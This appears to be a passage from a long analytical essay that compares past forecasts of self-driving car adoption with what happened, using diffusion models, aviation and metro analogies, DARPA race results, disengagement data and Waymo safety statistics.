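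Another objection is that people don't treat a radical innovation like an improved version of something familiar. SSTI's *When will everyone have a Connected Autonomous Vehicle?* (2018) describes a FedEx study which argues that earlier models assumed buyers already knew the technology and wanted a better version of it. Nobody had experience of a driverless car, and people tend to put off adopting radically new things, so the study questioned estimates that nearly the whole fleet would be automated by 2050. This objection is good for a car that costs tens of thousands of dollars but much weaker for a taxi ride, which, as Arbib and Seba note, anyone can try without commitment.

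### Asking people what they would pay

Instead of using past products, forecasters can ask people about the new one. Bansal and Kockelman, in *Forecasting Americans’ Long-Term Adoption of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, surveyed 2,167 Americans in June 2015. About 59% said they would pay nothing extra for full self-driving (level 4 on the US government scale of the time), and the rest said they would pay about $14,000 on average.

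Bansal and Kockelman then simulated these households year by year to 2045. Each year a household might sell a car, buy one, replace one, add equipment or do nothing. A household that bought a new car got full self-driving if it was willing to pay at least the current price, which started at $40,000, based on expert opinion. The eight scenarios differed in how fast that price fell, how fast willingness to pay rose and what regulators required.

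The forecast share of privately owned vehicles with full self-driving in 2045 ranged from 24.8% to 87.2%. The low figure assumes that the price falls 5% a year and willingness to pay stays flat. The high figure assumes that the price falls 10% a year and willingness to pay rises 10% a year. Over 30 years, the rates behind the high figure compound to a price of about $1,700 and a willingness to pay 17 times as high as in 2015. The survey measured what people would pay in 2015, so it can't be used to determine whether either change will happen. The spread of the results comes almost entirely from the assumed rates of change.

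The simulation's interim results are easier to check. It projected that 2.0% to 5.5% of private vehicles would have full self-driving by 2020, and 5.2% to 19.4% by 2025. Even the lowest figure for 2025 would mean around 13 million vehicles, but the true number is zero because nobody has sold one. All eight scenarios were wrong because they all assumed the technology would go on sale almost immediately, so running many scenarios did not protect the forecast from that error.

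Bansal and Kockelman list several forecasts of self-driving car adoption from 2014 and 2015. For 2035, these range from about 9% of the world's car sales (IHS, a market research firm) to 75% of light vehicles in the US (Navigant, a consultancy). Most of the forecasters on the list expected cars that drive themselves to be on sale by now or very soon, so the middle of the list may not be a sensible compromise.

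### Fleet turnover

A technology can account for most new car sales long before it is in most cars on the road, because old cars stay in use. Americans had about 247 million passenger vehicles in 2020, according to Arbib and Seba, and Libby reports that they buy about 16 million new ones a year, so new vehicles replace about 6.5% of the fleet annually. Even if every new car sold from tomorrow were driverless, replacing half the fleet would take nearly eight years, and replacing all of it would take more than 15.

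Sales never switch all at once, so the real lag is longer. If the driverless share of new sales rises steadily from zero to 100% over 20 years and every car lasts 15 years, half of new cars will be driverless in year 10, but only one in six cars on the road will be.

Driverless cars' share of miles traveled is somewhat larger than their share of the fleet because people drive new cars more. Litman gives averages of about 15,000 miles in a car's first year, 10,000 by its tenth and 5,000 by its fifteenth. At those averages, driverless cars in the same example would cover about a fifth of all miles in year 10. Litman's projections therefore always have the largest number for sales, a smaller one for travel and the smallest for the fleet, and a forecaster can easily make a forecast sound more or less dramatic by choosing among them.

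Litman used the same arithmetic to argue against optimistic forecasts. The 2014 article said that for most travel to be autonomous by 2035, most new vehicles after 2025 would have to be autonomous and Americans would have to buy new vehicles at three times the usual rate. Owners would also have to scrap many working cars merely because the cars weren't autonomous.

Arbib and Seba predicted that owners would abandon nearly 100 million vehicles, because keeping a car would cost more than taking driverless taxis. They also argued that fleet turnover would not limit the speed of the change, because far fewer cars would be needed. A private car is in use about 4% of the time, and they assumed a taxi would be in use 40% of the time. Their model requires only 26 million driverless taxis in 2030, which is less than two years of US car sales.

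The reply is sound in principle, but the numbers would be hard to achieve. Those 26 million cars would have to provide 5.7 trillion passenger miles a year, or 600 a day each. If each car is in use 40% of the time, that is more than 60 passenger miles per hour of service, which at city speeds means carrying at least two passengers nearly all the time. The forecast therefore depends on most people sharing rides with strangers as well as giving up their cars.

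### Litman's projections in 2014 and 2026

Litman has published projections for long enough that we can see how they aged.

| | January 2014 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed first sale | About 2020 | Late 2020s |
| Share of new sales in the 2040s | About 50% | 20–40% |
| Share of the fleet in the 2040s | About 30% | 10–20% |
| Share of travel in the 2040s | About 40% | 10–30% |

The 2026 edition isn't entirely consistent. Its summary gives 2045 as the earliest year in which autonomous vehicles could make up half of new sales, and 2060 as the earliest for half of the fleet. Its table by decade, the source of the figures above, doesn't reach half of new sales until the 2050s. The 2045 date makes sense only as the early end of the range, and someone who quotes it alone will think the projection has hardly changed since 2014, although the table shows a delay of roughly a decade.

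Litman's forecast slipped mainly because he pushed back the assumed date of first sale by seven or eight years in the 12 years between his two projections. The dates in his warning about scrapping working cars also moved later, and he now writes that almost all vehicles made after 2035 would have to be autonomous for most travel to be autonomous by 2045. His base rate of several decades from first sale to saturation did not change, and nothing that happened in those 12 years could have tested it.

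### How well the two classes did

Forecasts based on electronics did badly on their near-term dates. Arbib and Seba expected approval in 2021, but it didn't come, at least not for the car they described, which has no steering wheel and needs no human help anywhere. Their forecast of 95% of passenger miles by 2030 is still open, but Waymo's share of US driving was about 0.006% in the spring of 2026 and would have to grow roughly tenfold every year to reach that. Keeney's launch date, the end of 2019, was much better. If one suburb counts as a launch, it was less than a year early, since Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public in October 2020. But the dominance Keeney forecast for the late 2020s now looks as unlikely as Arbib and Seba's 95%.

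Libby nevertheless considers the RethinkX forecast largely vindicated, since robotaxi services did start in large cities and are growing quickly. Libby has a point about the form the technology took. In 2017 many forecasters still expected driverless cars to be privately owned, and Arbib and Seba were right that fleets would come first. But Libby doesn't mention that the change failed to start in 2021 as predicted, and the report's main claim was about how fast it would happen.

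Households haven't bought driverless cars in any number, but this favors the car-feature class less than it seems to, because nobody sells them the cars. A base rate for how fast buyers take up an option can't be tested until they can buy it. A forecaster who expected smartphone-like adoption from a launch in 2030 would have been just as right so far.

Both classes consist mostly of products that households buy, while the first real deployment of driverless cars was a service run by companies that own them. We can see how much this matters by treating October 2020 as the launch and all US driving as the eventual market. On the fast curve, driverless cars would have had about 40% of that market by the spring of 2026, and on the slow curve about 1.7%. The actual share was nearly 300 times smaller than the slow curve's figure.

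The Bass model assumes that anyone who wants the product can buy it from the first day. For most of those years, most Americans couldn't have hailed a driverless car even if they wanted to, because none operated where they lived. The number of cars the company built, the cities it mapped and the permits it held limited how many people could ride, and p and q describe none of these. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the public is 300 times more reluctant than buyers of automatic transmissions were.

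A better method would apply the curves to each city separately, starting when its service opens to everyone, and forecast the opening dates some other way. Fleet turnover would also affect the forecast differently, because a taxi company can add cars without waiting for anyone to scrap an old one, and a household can take more taxis for years before it sells its second car.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about cost. If a driverless taxi is far cheaper than owning a car, people may give up cars much faster than fleet turnover suggests. Arbib and Seba estimate 16 cents a mile, but they assume that a mile with a passenger costs the same as a mile driven. Waymo's cars in California run empty for nearly half their miles. At that rate, 16 cents per mile driven becomes about 31 cents per mile with a passenger, only slightly less than the 34 cents Arbib and Seba give for running a car that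 is already paid off. Litman expects driverless taxis to cost less than human-driven ones but more than driving one's own car. If so, most households that own cars would keep them.

Fleets may also be only a temporary stage. In *The Future of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gordon, Kaplan and colleagues (2018) used a threshold model, in which people differ in how much they gain from a technology and each adopts it once it is worth the price to them. They predicted that private ownership would prevail after a transition period, as it did with computers, tractors and cars, because the vehicles would get cheaper and owners would want them adapted to their own tastes. Nothing so far contradicts this. If they are right, Litman's class is the right one for a later period that hasn't started yet.

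### What a diffusion curve leaves out

In all of these models, t counts years from launch. The date of half adoption is the launch date plus the time to half adoption, so a five-year error in the launch date makes the forecast wrong by five years. Sales histories can't reduce that error, because they begin only once someone has managed to make the product. Sadat Lavasani Bozorg's dissertation assumes that its curve starts in 2025, which puts the end in 2059. If the first sale comes in 2032, the same curve ends in 2066.

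How much an error in the launch date matters depends on what the forecast is for. In *What If Autonomous Taxis Arrive Late…?*, Keeney (2017) argued that ARK's valuation of driverless taxi companies at more than $2 trillion was not very sensitive to the launch date. An investor can reason this way up to a point. If all the profits arrive three years late, discounting at 10% a year cuts their present value by only about a quarter. But a city deciding whether to build a car park needs to know in which decade driverless taxis will arrive.

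Litman wrote in 2026 that a reliable car able to drive itself in all normal conditions might be five years away or 25. The fast and slow Bass curves reach half adoption 22 years apart, so a forecaster who knew which class of products was right would still have nearly as much uncertainty, 20 years, from the launch date alone.

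## Forecasting from aircraft autopilot

Sales histories can't show whether a car will ever drive without someone ready to take over. To answer that question, many people looked to aircraft, which have had autopilots for about a century and still have pilots. The comparison led some to expect that a human would stay in charge of every car, and others to expect that driver assistance would grow step by step into autonomy.

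### What an autopilot does and why pilots stayed

An ordinary autopilot does much less than its name suggests. *Automated Flight Control*, a training chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how one works. The pilot sets a goal, such as a heading of 270°. The system compares this with the current heading and calculates which way to turn and how steeply to bank, and small motors then move the control surfaces. The autopilot will hold the new heading "until fuel starvation" if nobody changes it, and if the pilot sets a steeper climb than the engines can sustain, the aircraft will stall. More advanced systems follow a programmed route, and some can land an airliner. The pilot still chooses the goals, checks that the right mode is on and takes over when something goes wrong.

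Pilots stayed partly because regulators approved autopilots on the assumption that they would. According to *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, a policy the FAA first proposed in 1999, the agency had traditionally certified autopilots as conveniences that reduce the crew's workload but don't relieve the crew of any responsibility. In its guidance, the FAA told at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times. The continued presence of pilots is therefore weak evidence of what autopilots could do.

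Pilots stayed even though they were imperfect monitors. The same policy describes a 1991 incident in which the crew of an airliner cruising at about 31,000 feet noticed a warning light for the navigation system, checked their instruments, and found the aircraft in a steep bank. The airliner lost nearly 10,000 feet before the pilots regained control, but nobody was hurt. Investigators found that an autopilot fault could roll an aircraft too slowly for a crew to feel it.

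### The lessons people drew

Jack Opiola, a transport consultant, gave the bluntest forecast in a panel of comments printed with Litman's 2014 article. He accepted that cars would park themselves and cruise on highways, but he expected a human to stay near the controls, as an aircraft's captain does. He said a car that could drive itself on both interstates and congested city streets was "a lifetime away", and that one driving through a city, among pedestrians, buses and roadworks, while the driver read a newspaper "just isn't going to happen in our lifetimes". Opiola also doubted that programming and computing power would be good enough, but the comparison with an aircraft's captain doesn't support that engineering claim.

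David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT and a qualified pilot, made a more careful case in his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*. MIT News' *Robots and us* summarizes his examples. Planners first expected the Apollo astronauts to be little more than passengers, but the astronauts handled the moon landings. Engineers expected submersibles to become fully autonomous, but found that they worked better when they had even a little communication with people. Mindell predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. He told IEEE Spectrum that he expected them only in niches with well-controlled conditions, such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases. He said that human judgment tempered the autonomy in every one of the book's 30 to 40 examples.

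The apparent strength of that base rate depends on which examples were included. Mindell's examples in these interviews came from space, the deep sea and aviation, where human operators had stayed, but lifts and some metros already ran without them.

The step-by-step view, that driver assistance would lead to driverless cars, was also common, according to Jalopnik's *Automation Transformed How Pilots Fly Planes*. Tesla sold Autopilot, a driver assistance system that drivers had to supervise, and planned to improve it until they no longer had to. Aviation is an odd precedent for this plan, because airlines kept their pilots even after autopilots had progressed from holding a heading to landing airliners.

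Other researchers studied the same cockpit automation and wanted to remove the driver sooner. *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving* (Norman 2016) summarizes a paper by the design researcher Don Norman, Steve Casner of NASA and the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins. They warned that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security, because people are bad at staying alert when little happens. According to Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*, the better such a system works, the more it may encourage people to stop watching, even though it is safe only if they keep watching. Norman had already argued in 2015 that "we need automation sooner, not later".

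### Where cars and aircraft differ

The comparison between cars and aircraft involves at least six differences, and they don't all point the same way.

| Feature | Airliner | Car | Effect on removing the human from a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of traffic | Controllers keep aircraft apart | Drivers sort it out among themselves | Harder |
| Unpredictable others nearby | Few | Pedestrians, cyclists, animals, other drivers | Harder |
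| Time to react | Often minutes at cruising height | Often a second or less | Easier to justify, because the human is a poor backup |
| Training | Professional crews | Ordinary drivers | Easier to justify, for the same reason |
| Certification | Regulators approve each design with a crew in mind | US makers certify their own cars, and states set many of the rules on driverless operation | Easier to start somewhere |
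| Stopping | Impossible in the air | Usually possible | Easier |

Litman focuses on the first two rows. He argues that driving in mixed traffic is more complex than flying and needs software orders of magnitude more complex. If those rows were all that mattered, pilotless airliners should have come before driverless taxis.

Time to react determines whether a human can recover when automation fails. The crew in the 1991 incident had thousands of feet to spare. Norman estimates that a driver needs at least 10 seconds to notice and understand a problem, during which a car at 60 mph travels about 900 feet. Pilots can take minutes to do the same, but at cruising altitude they usually have that long. They also train for the job. Casner told Jalopnik that aviation had worked hard to train people to use automation, but that in cars he saw only "assumptions".

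To certify an airliner, aviation regulators expect any single type of failure that would destroy it to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. American drivers kill roughly one person per 100 million miles, or one per 3.3 million hours at an average of 30 mph. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a car that only has to beat human drivers has to meet a standard hundreds of times less strict. Its maker can also start in a single state that allows it, as Waymo did in Arizona.

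A car's ability to stop probably matters most. If an aircraft's automation disengages in mid-air, someone has to take over at once. A car can usually brake and wait while a person in an office looks through its cameras. Stopping can cause problems, as the blocked junctions in San Francisco's power cut showed, but it gives a remote adviser time that a remote pilot would not have.

### How the forecasts turned out

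Opiola's forecast was wrong within about a decade. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 and began taking public riders on freeways in November 2025, so even the strict version of the forecast, which covered both city centres and interstates, has failed. One could argue that Waymo's use of remote staff doesn't meet Opiola's condition of "without human assist", but passengers can now routinely read a newspaper while the car drives through city traffic, which he had ruled out.

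Opiola was right to ask how far the human has to be from the controls. An airliner usually has two pilots to itself, but Waymo's remote assistants work in another building and help many cars at once. Waymo had about 70 of them on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to *Advice, not control*, a forum discussion started by xnx (2026). That is one assistant for every 43 cars, though not all the cars are on the road at once.

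Mindell's record is mixed. He was wrong to expect driverless cars to stay in niches, and many people have proved willing to let a large company do the driving. He also said there was no evidence that removing human judgment would make driving safer. That was fair in 2015, but Electrek (2026) cites peer-reviewed research in which Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 85% lower than human drivers' rate.

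Mindell was right that people would stay involved. In a talk at Google, transcribed on VoiceTube, he said that automation rarely replaces a human job one for one and often just shifts the work around. Robotaxis, for example, have created work for remote advisers and for people who go out to close car doors. His best analogy was the submersible that does better with a little communication, which resembles a Waymo car much more than an airliner with two pilots does.

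However, his broader claim that state-of-the-art vehicles still have a driver or pilot "somewhere in the network" is hard to prove wrong if any remote person can count as the driver. A modern lift has an emergency phone with a person at the other end, but people don't usually say it has an operator. His prediction about which kind of car would be most successful is still open. Driver assistance is in millions of private cars, while Waymo does a tiny fraction of American driving.

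The most reliable lesson from aircraft autopilot was that supervised systems would stay supervised for a long time. Tesla released Autopilot in 2015, and *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) notes that drivers of customer-owned Teslas were still legally responsible for the cars in August 2026.

### Whether driver assistance can grow into autonomy

Waymo's August 2026 blog post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, calls the step-by-step path to full autonomy a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top until the climber reaches it. Waymo argues that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for the driving, because human supervisors and simulations may mask new situations without anyone noticing. For example, if a driver brakes early for a wobbling cyclist, no one learns what the software would have done. Waymo concludes that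 only a purpose-built system that has driven with no human in the car can safely reach full autonomy.

Waymo has an obvious interest in this conclusion. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company wanted to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with Waymo's head start. Waymo's post also criticizes relying on cameras alone and using a single neural network to turn raw sensor data into steering. Tesla does both, but neither has much to do with the step-by-step path. A company could build a driverless car from scratch with only cameras, or sell driver assistance that uses laser sensors.

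In January 2026 Tesla began offering taxi rides without an employee on board to monitor the car, although in mid-March Electrek reported that only one such car was running at a time, in a small part of Austin. For a while Tesla had monitors follow in another car instead, according to Electrek's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. In November, Fort Worth became the seventh city where Tesla offered rides without monitors (IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026)).

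If "false summit" means that a company can't get from driver assistance to driverless cars, Tesla has disproved it. Waymo's narrower claim, that *simply* improving driver assistance isn't enough, holds up better. Tesla also needed employees in the front seat, then chase cars, and it began in a small area. Tesla hasn't shown that its path is as safe, either. It reported no "notable" incident in its first 380,000 unsupervised miles, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, but that is far too little driving to draw any conclusion about deaths. As of March, Tesla was withholding the descriptions of its crashes from public reports.

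The step-by-step path wasn't obviously faster either. Google's project began in 2009 and had cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel in 2017, about eight years later. Tesla took just over ten years to get from Autopilot to rides without a monitor, though it had a product to sell in the meantime.

So far Tesla has removed the human only from taxis that it runs itself. The Cybercab was carrying passengers in Austin and Dallas by early December 2026, according to Kothari. Tesla had said in October that customers might receive the car by the end of the year. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, objects that customers wouldn't be able to use it. An owner can't supervise a car that has no controls, so private use has to wait until Tesla can offer unsupervised driving.

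### What metros and lifts would have predicted

Push-button lifts that passengers could operate themselves existed by about 1900. Many American buildings still employed lift operators in 1950, and the job had almost disappeared by the 1970s. Automation has had more varied effects on metro staffing. Trains on London's Victoria line have driven themselves between stations since it opened in 1968, but they still have a driver in the cab. Lille opened a metro with no driver or attendant on its trains in 1983, and Paris finished converting its oldest line to driverless trains in 2012.

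A forecaster who started from these cases would have expected the human to leave the vehicle eventually. They would probably have predicted a service run by one organization, in a place it had prepared, with staff watching from a control room. That describes a robotaxi service well, and much better than a forecast based on aircraft autopilot would. But tunnels and lift shafts keep everyone else out, so the forecaster would have expected driverless vehicles on campuses and airport links, much as Mindell did, and not on the streets of San Francisco. They would also have had trouble predicting the date, because lifts took about half a century to go from push buttons to the end of the operator's job, while Waymo took three years to go from testing with no driver to a public service.

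Unlike lifts, metros and cars, aircraft can't stop when something goes wrong. This only partly explains why aircraft still have pilots, because ordinary trains can stop too, and nearly all of them still have drivers.

### Test the feature, not the resemblance

A forecaster who uses an analogy should state which causal feature the two cases are supposed to share, and then test that feature alone. Opiola's comparison works only if a person at the controls can intervene in time. Anyone could have tested that for cars by comparing how long drivers take to react with how long they have. The analogy with a captain fails this test, however similar the two kinds of automation look.

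Mindell's comparison relies instead on the fact that machines meet situations their designers didn't foresee. This is true of cars too, but a car can usually stop and wait, so the human who helps it doesn't have to be on board. This similarity therefore supports a forecast that people would help cars from a distance, which is what happened.

The forecaster also has to get the facts of the original case right. Norman and his co-authors described a 1988 Airbus crash as a struggle between the crew and the automation. John Lauber, a former member of the US accident investigation board, told them that the captain had deliberately flown so low and slowly that the plane could not clear the trees. Norman published a correction and said that the paper's argument was unaffected. That is reasonable because the paper had plenty of other evidence, but a forecast based mainly on that crash would have lost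 its support.

To assess the step-by-step path, a forecaster would need to test whether supervised use makes a system reliable enough to run without supervision. Aircraft can't provide this test, because regulators required a crew no matter how good the autopilot became. The forecaster would need to know how quickly failures that require a human are becoming rarer in cars.

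## Forecasting from the DARPA races and test mileage

A forecaster in the early 2010s could judge how quickly failures were becoming rarer from the record of robot cars, mostly three races that DARPA held between 2004 and 2007 and the test miles Google had driven since 2009. Progress in both was very fast, and some of the people behind it expected ordinary families to use driverless cars within about five years.

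### Three races in under four years

| Race | Course | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | Mojave Desert, from Barstow to Primm | 142 miles | Nobody finished, and the best car went 7.4 miles |
| October 2005 | Desert near Primm | 132 miles | Five cars finished, the fastest in just under seven hours |
| November 2007 | Streets of a closed air base at Victorville, California | About 60 miles | Six cars finished, the first in just over four hours |

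Congress had given the armed forces a goal of making a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, and DARPA offered a $1 million prize to speed up the research. DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) lists how each car in the first race failed. Fifteen teams qualified, but two withdrew and four of the cars never left the start area. One car flipped at its first right-angled turn. Another stopped on a hill with its engine running because it didn't apply enough throttle. The leader, from Pittsburgh, got stuck on a bank of earth on a mountain road.

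Nineteen months later, five cars completed a similar course. Stanford University's car won at an average of 19.1 mph, according to Vision Systems Design. The 2007 race was harder in a different way, because the cars had to merge, park and cross junctions among other robots and human drivers.

The longest distance driven grew 18-fold between the first two races, or one doubling every four and a half months. If that trend had continued, by the end of 2010 a car would have been able to drive a million miles without failing. The calculation is only an illustration, but it shows how misleading the most natural reading of the results was.

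### Google's thousand miles

Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon race teams, including Sebastian Thrun and Chris Urmson. In early 2009, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, challenged the engineers to drive ten difficult 100-mile routes in California without human intervention, according to Waymo's *In the driver's seat* (2020). The team finished the first route by December 2009 and the last in mid-2010. Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute (2010) reported that by October 2010, Google's eight cars had driven more than 1,000 miles with no intervention and more than 140,000 with only slight human help.

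Templeton, who followed the field closely, wrote in *Google robocar breakthrough* that Google had reached this level sooner than he and many others had predicted. Thrun, who led the project, said that deployment was still more than eight years away, according to Robohub's *Google’ self-driving cars have racked up 140,000 driverless miles on California roads* (2010). Waymo opened its service to the public almost exactly ten years later.

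### The forecasts that followed

Later forecasts from the same project were bolder. When California legalised the testing of self-driving cars in September 2012, Brin said you could count on one hand the years until ordinary people could experience the technology, which meant by September 2017 at the latest. Waymo was carrying members of the public near Phoenix by then, but with an employee behind the wheel. Brin was two or three years too early, depending on whether you count from Waymo's first driverless rides for passengers or from its public opening, and even then only one suburban area had the service.

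In a 2015 TED talk, Urmson, who then headed the project, said that his elder son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't get one. That put the deadline at about the end of 2019. In May 2019 Brooks quoted an article in The Ringer that contrasted this hope with Urmson's new view that driverless cars would join the roads gradually "over the next 30 to 50 years".

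Urmson's two statements are partly about different events, so the gap between them doesn't simply show that he moved a single date by decades. A teenager can do without a licence only if driverless cars are available nearly everywhere he wants to go, while the later statement was about how long the technology would take to spread. A commenter on Brooks's post collected other interviews in which Urmson expected small-scale services and tens of thousands of vehicles within five years. He was right about the services but wrong about the number of vehicles. Waymo had about 3,800 cars in September 2026. Brooks took the 30 to 50 years as a forecast of when level 5 would arrive, but the interviews fit a forecast of slow spread at least as well.

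Brooks was more convincing about what was holding the cars back. He replied to a reader impressed by Tesla's Autopilot on the motorway that "average case performance does not include edge case performance". Edge cases are situations that a car meets only once in many thousands of miles, so a race or a good demonstration is unlikely to include many of them.

### Finishing once and failing rarely

Suppose that a car fails at random, once every m miles on average. The chance that it drives d miles without failing is

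e^(−d/m)

In the 2005 DARPA race, 23 cars started and five finished. If all the cars had been equally reliable, that would imply an average of one race-ending failure about every 87 miles. The best cars were presumably more reliable than that, but a car that averaged one such failure every 190 miles would still have had an even chance of finishing, and it would be far too unreliable for a commercial taxi service.

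Completing Google's ten routes did not require high reliability either, because a tally of completed routes leaves out any failed attempts. A car that needed help once every 100 miles on average would complete a 100-mile route without help 37% of the time. A team that kept trying could expect to complete all ten in about 27 attempts.

The organisers had also removed much of what makes driving difficult. DARPA gave the 2005 teams the route as a list of coordinates, one every 72 metres and more in difficult patches, according to the encyclopedia article *DARPA Grand Challenge (2005)*. DARPA could also pause a car during the race, and it subtracted the pauses from the car's time. In 2007 it controlled who was on the course, and there were no pedestrians. These choices were sensible for a research prize, since most earlier robots had moved very slowly and DARPA wanted to see military speeds.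 But because of them, even a precise failure rate from the races would apply only to an empty desert or an air base.

A commercial service needs failures to be rare over millions of ordinary miles. Going from one failure per 1,000 miles to one per million is a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings. That takes ten years at one doubling a year, five years at two a year, and 20 years at one every two years. The forecast therefore depends much more on the assumed doubling time than on how well the car drives today. Andrej Karpathy, who used to run the AI side of Tesla's Autopilot, calls this gradual improvement the "march of nines" and expects other AI systems to go through it.

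Passengers would hardly notice most of this progress. A car that fails once every 1,000 miles would complete 99.6% of 4.25-mile rides (Waymo's average in California) without trouble, so a visitor could take a dozen and conclude that the problem was solved. Waymo was driving 3.9 million miles a week in the spring of 2026. At that mileage, one failure per 1,000 miles would mean 3,900 failures a week, and one per million miles would mean about four.

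The number of doublings also depends on which human standard the car must match. The table uses US averages from RAND's *To Hit the Road, Driverless Cars Must Be Safe, Not Perfect* (2015) and later RAND testimony. For deaths, it uses the slightly lower figure in the calculation below.

| Event in human driving | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles per event | Doublings needed from 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
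| Crash | 185 | 540,000 | 9 |
| Injury | 78 | 1.3 million | 10 |
| Death | 1.09 | 92 million | 16 or 17 |

The last column assumes that every failure would cause the event in question, which is far too pessimistic. If only one failure in 100 would have caused a crash, the car needs six or seven fewer doublings to match human drivers on crashes. A forecaster who knows the failure rate but not this fraction can easily be wrong by several years.

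### Where the 275 million miles come from

By October 2016 Google's cars had driven 2 million miles, which Fortune (2016) described as the equivalent of 300 years of human driving experience. Earlier that year, the RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock had calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles it would take to show that such cars were safe.

Their best-known figure takes one line to derive. American drivers had a rate r of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, a tester needs a death-free run so long that a car with the human death rate would manage it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives

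n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's 2 million miles were less than 1% of it. Human drivers would cause about 0.02 deaths on average over 2 million miles, so the absence of deaths in Google's tests was no evidence that its cars were safer or less safe than human drivers.

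Even a car exactly as safe as a human driver would fail the test 95% of the time, because it would average three deaths in 275 million miles. A car would need to be about 13 times as safe as a human driver to have an 80% chance of passing. If one death occurs, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take nearly 100 deaths, or almost 9 billion miles at the human rate.

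Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale, and that they would need other methods as well. This would support a forecast that driverless cars were decades away only if someone demanded that proof, and nobody did. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, based on simulations, supervised driving and its own safety reviews. It drove only about 74,000 miles there without a driver that year, according to company figures that *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites. Its driverless mileage reached 275 million only around the middle of 2026, when it was already operating in more than ten cities.

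### What disengagement reports could tell a forecaster

For years the best public evidence on failure rates came from California. The state required companies that tested with a human driver to report each year how many miles they drove and how often the automation disengaged. A disengagement meant that the automation handed control to the driver or the driver took over for safety reasons. These are the averages from the filings by Google and then Waymo.

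| Reporting year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 11,000 |
| 2019 | 13,200 |
| 2020 | 29,900 |
| 2021 | 8,000 |

Between 2015 and 2020 the average rose 24-fold, or a little less than one doubling a year. A forecaster who extended that trend would have missed the drop of nearly three-quarters in 2021. Waymo was then shifting its testing to the crowded streets of San Francisco and driving more than three times as many miles in the state. Its software is very unlikely to have become four times worse. The company chose where to test, and its move to harder streets lowered the average just as it was getting ready to offer rides there.

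The California filings also left out Arizona, where Waymo launched. Arizona had no such reporting rule, so nobody could use the filings to see how the cars were doing in the Phoenix suburbs. The filings covered testing with a human on board, so they also missed the most advanced driving once companies took the driver out.

How failures were defined caused as much trouble as which routes were driven. Google's first filing listed 341 disengagements in 424,000 miles, or one every 1,200 miles. The company simulated what would have happened if its drivers had not intervened and found that the car would have hit something in 13 cases, or once every 33,000 miles. Two of those cases involved traffic cones. If the distance between failures doubles every year, a forecast based on disengagements reaches the same target almost five years later than one based on simulated contacts.

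Companies also had some freedom to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety, so comparing companies was risky. Baidu reported a better figure than Waymo for 2019, based on about 108,000 miles. Cruise reported about 42,000 miles per disengagement for 2021, five times Waymo's figure, and lost its driverless permits two years later. Very large gaps were probably still informative. Uber was aiming for one intervention every 13 miles and falling well short, according to the article Brooks quoted in 2019, and different definitions are unlikely to explain a gap of several hundredfold between Uber and Waymo. Forecasters could therefore use the filings to separate serious contenders from beginners and to track one company's progress on the same kind of streets, but not to predict a launch date.

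Dividing incidents by test miles can also mislead if the two numbers come from different sources. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from a public database by the 23.4 million miles reported in California from December 2020 to November 2024, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. As the paper warns, the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses and software faults, so the similarity to the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles means very little.

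### What Waymo's crash record shows

The evidence improved considerably once Waymo was driving a lot with nobody at the wheel. In *Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, Victor, Kusano and colleagues examined its first million driverless miles, most of them around Phoenix, and found no reported injuries. This was encouraging but not conclusive, because human drivers would also have a roughly 14% chance of going a million miles without an injury crash, at the rate of about two per million miles that Waymo now publishes for human drivers in Phoenix.

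The answer was much clearer at 56.7 million miles. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*) compared Waymo's crashes up to January 2025 with those of human drivers on the same types of road in the same areas. Waymo had significantly lower rates of injury crashes, serious-injury crashes and crashes that set off an airbag. It had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Waymo's rate was not significantly higher than the human rate for any of the 11 crash types.

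Waymo has since extended the comparison, using the same methods, to 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag goes off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row means about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58.

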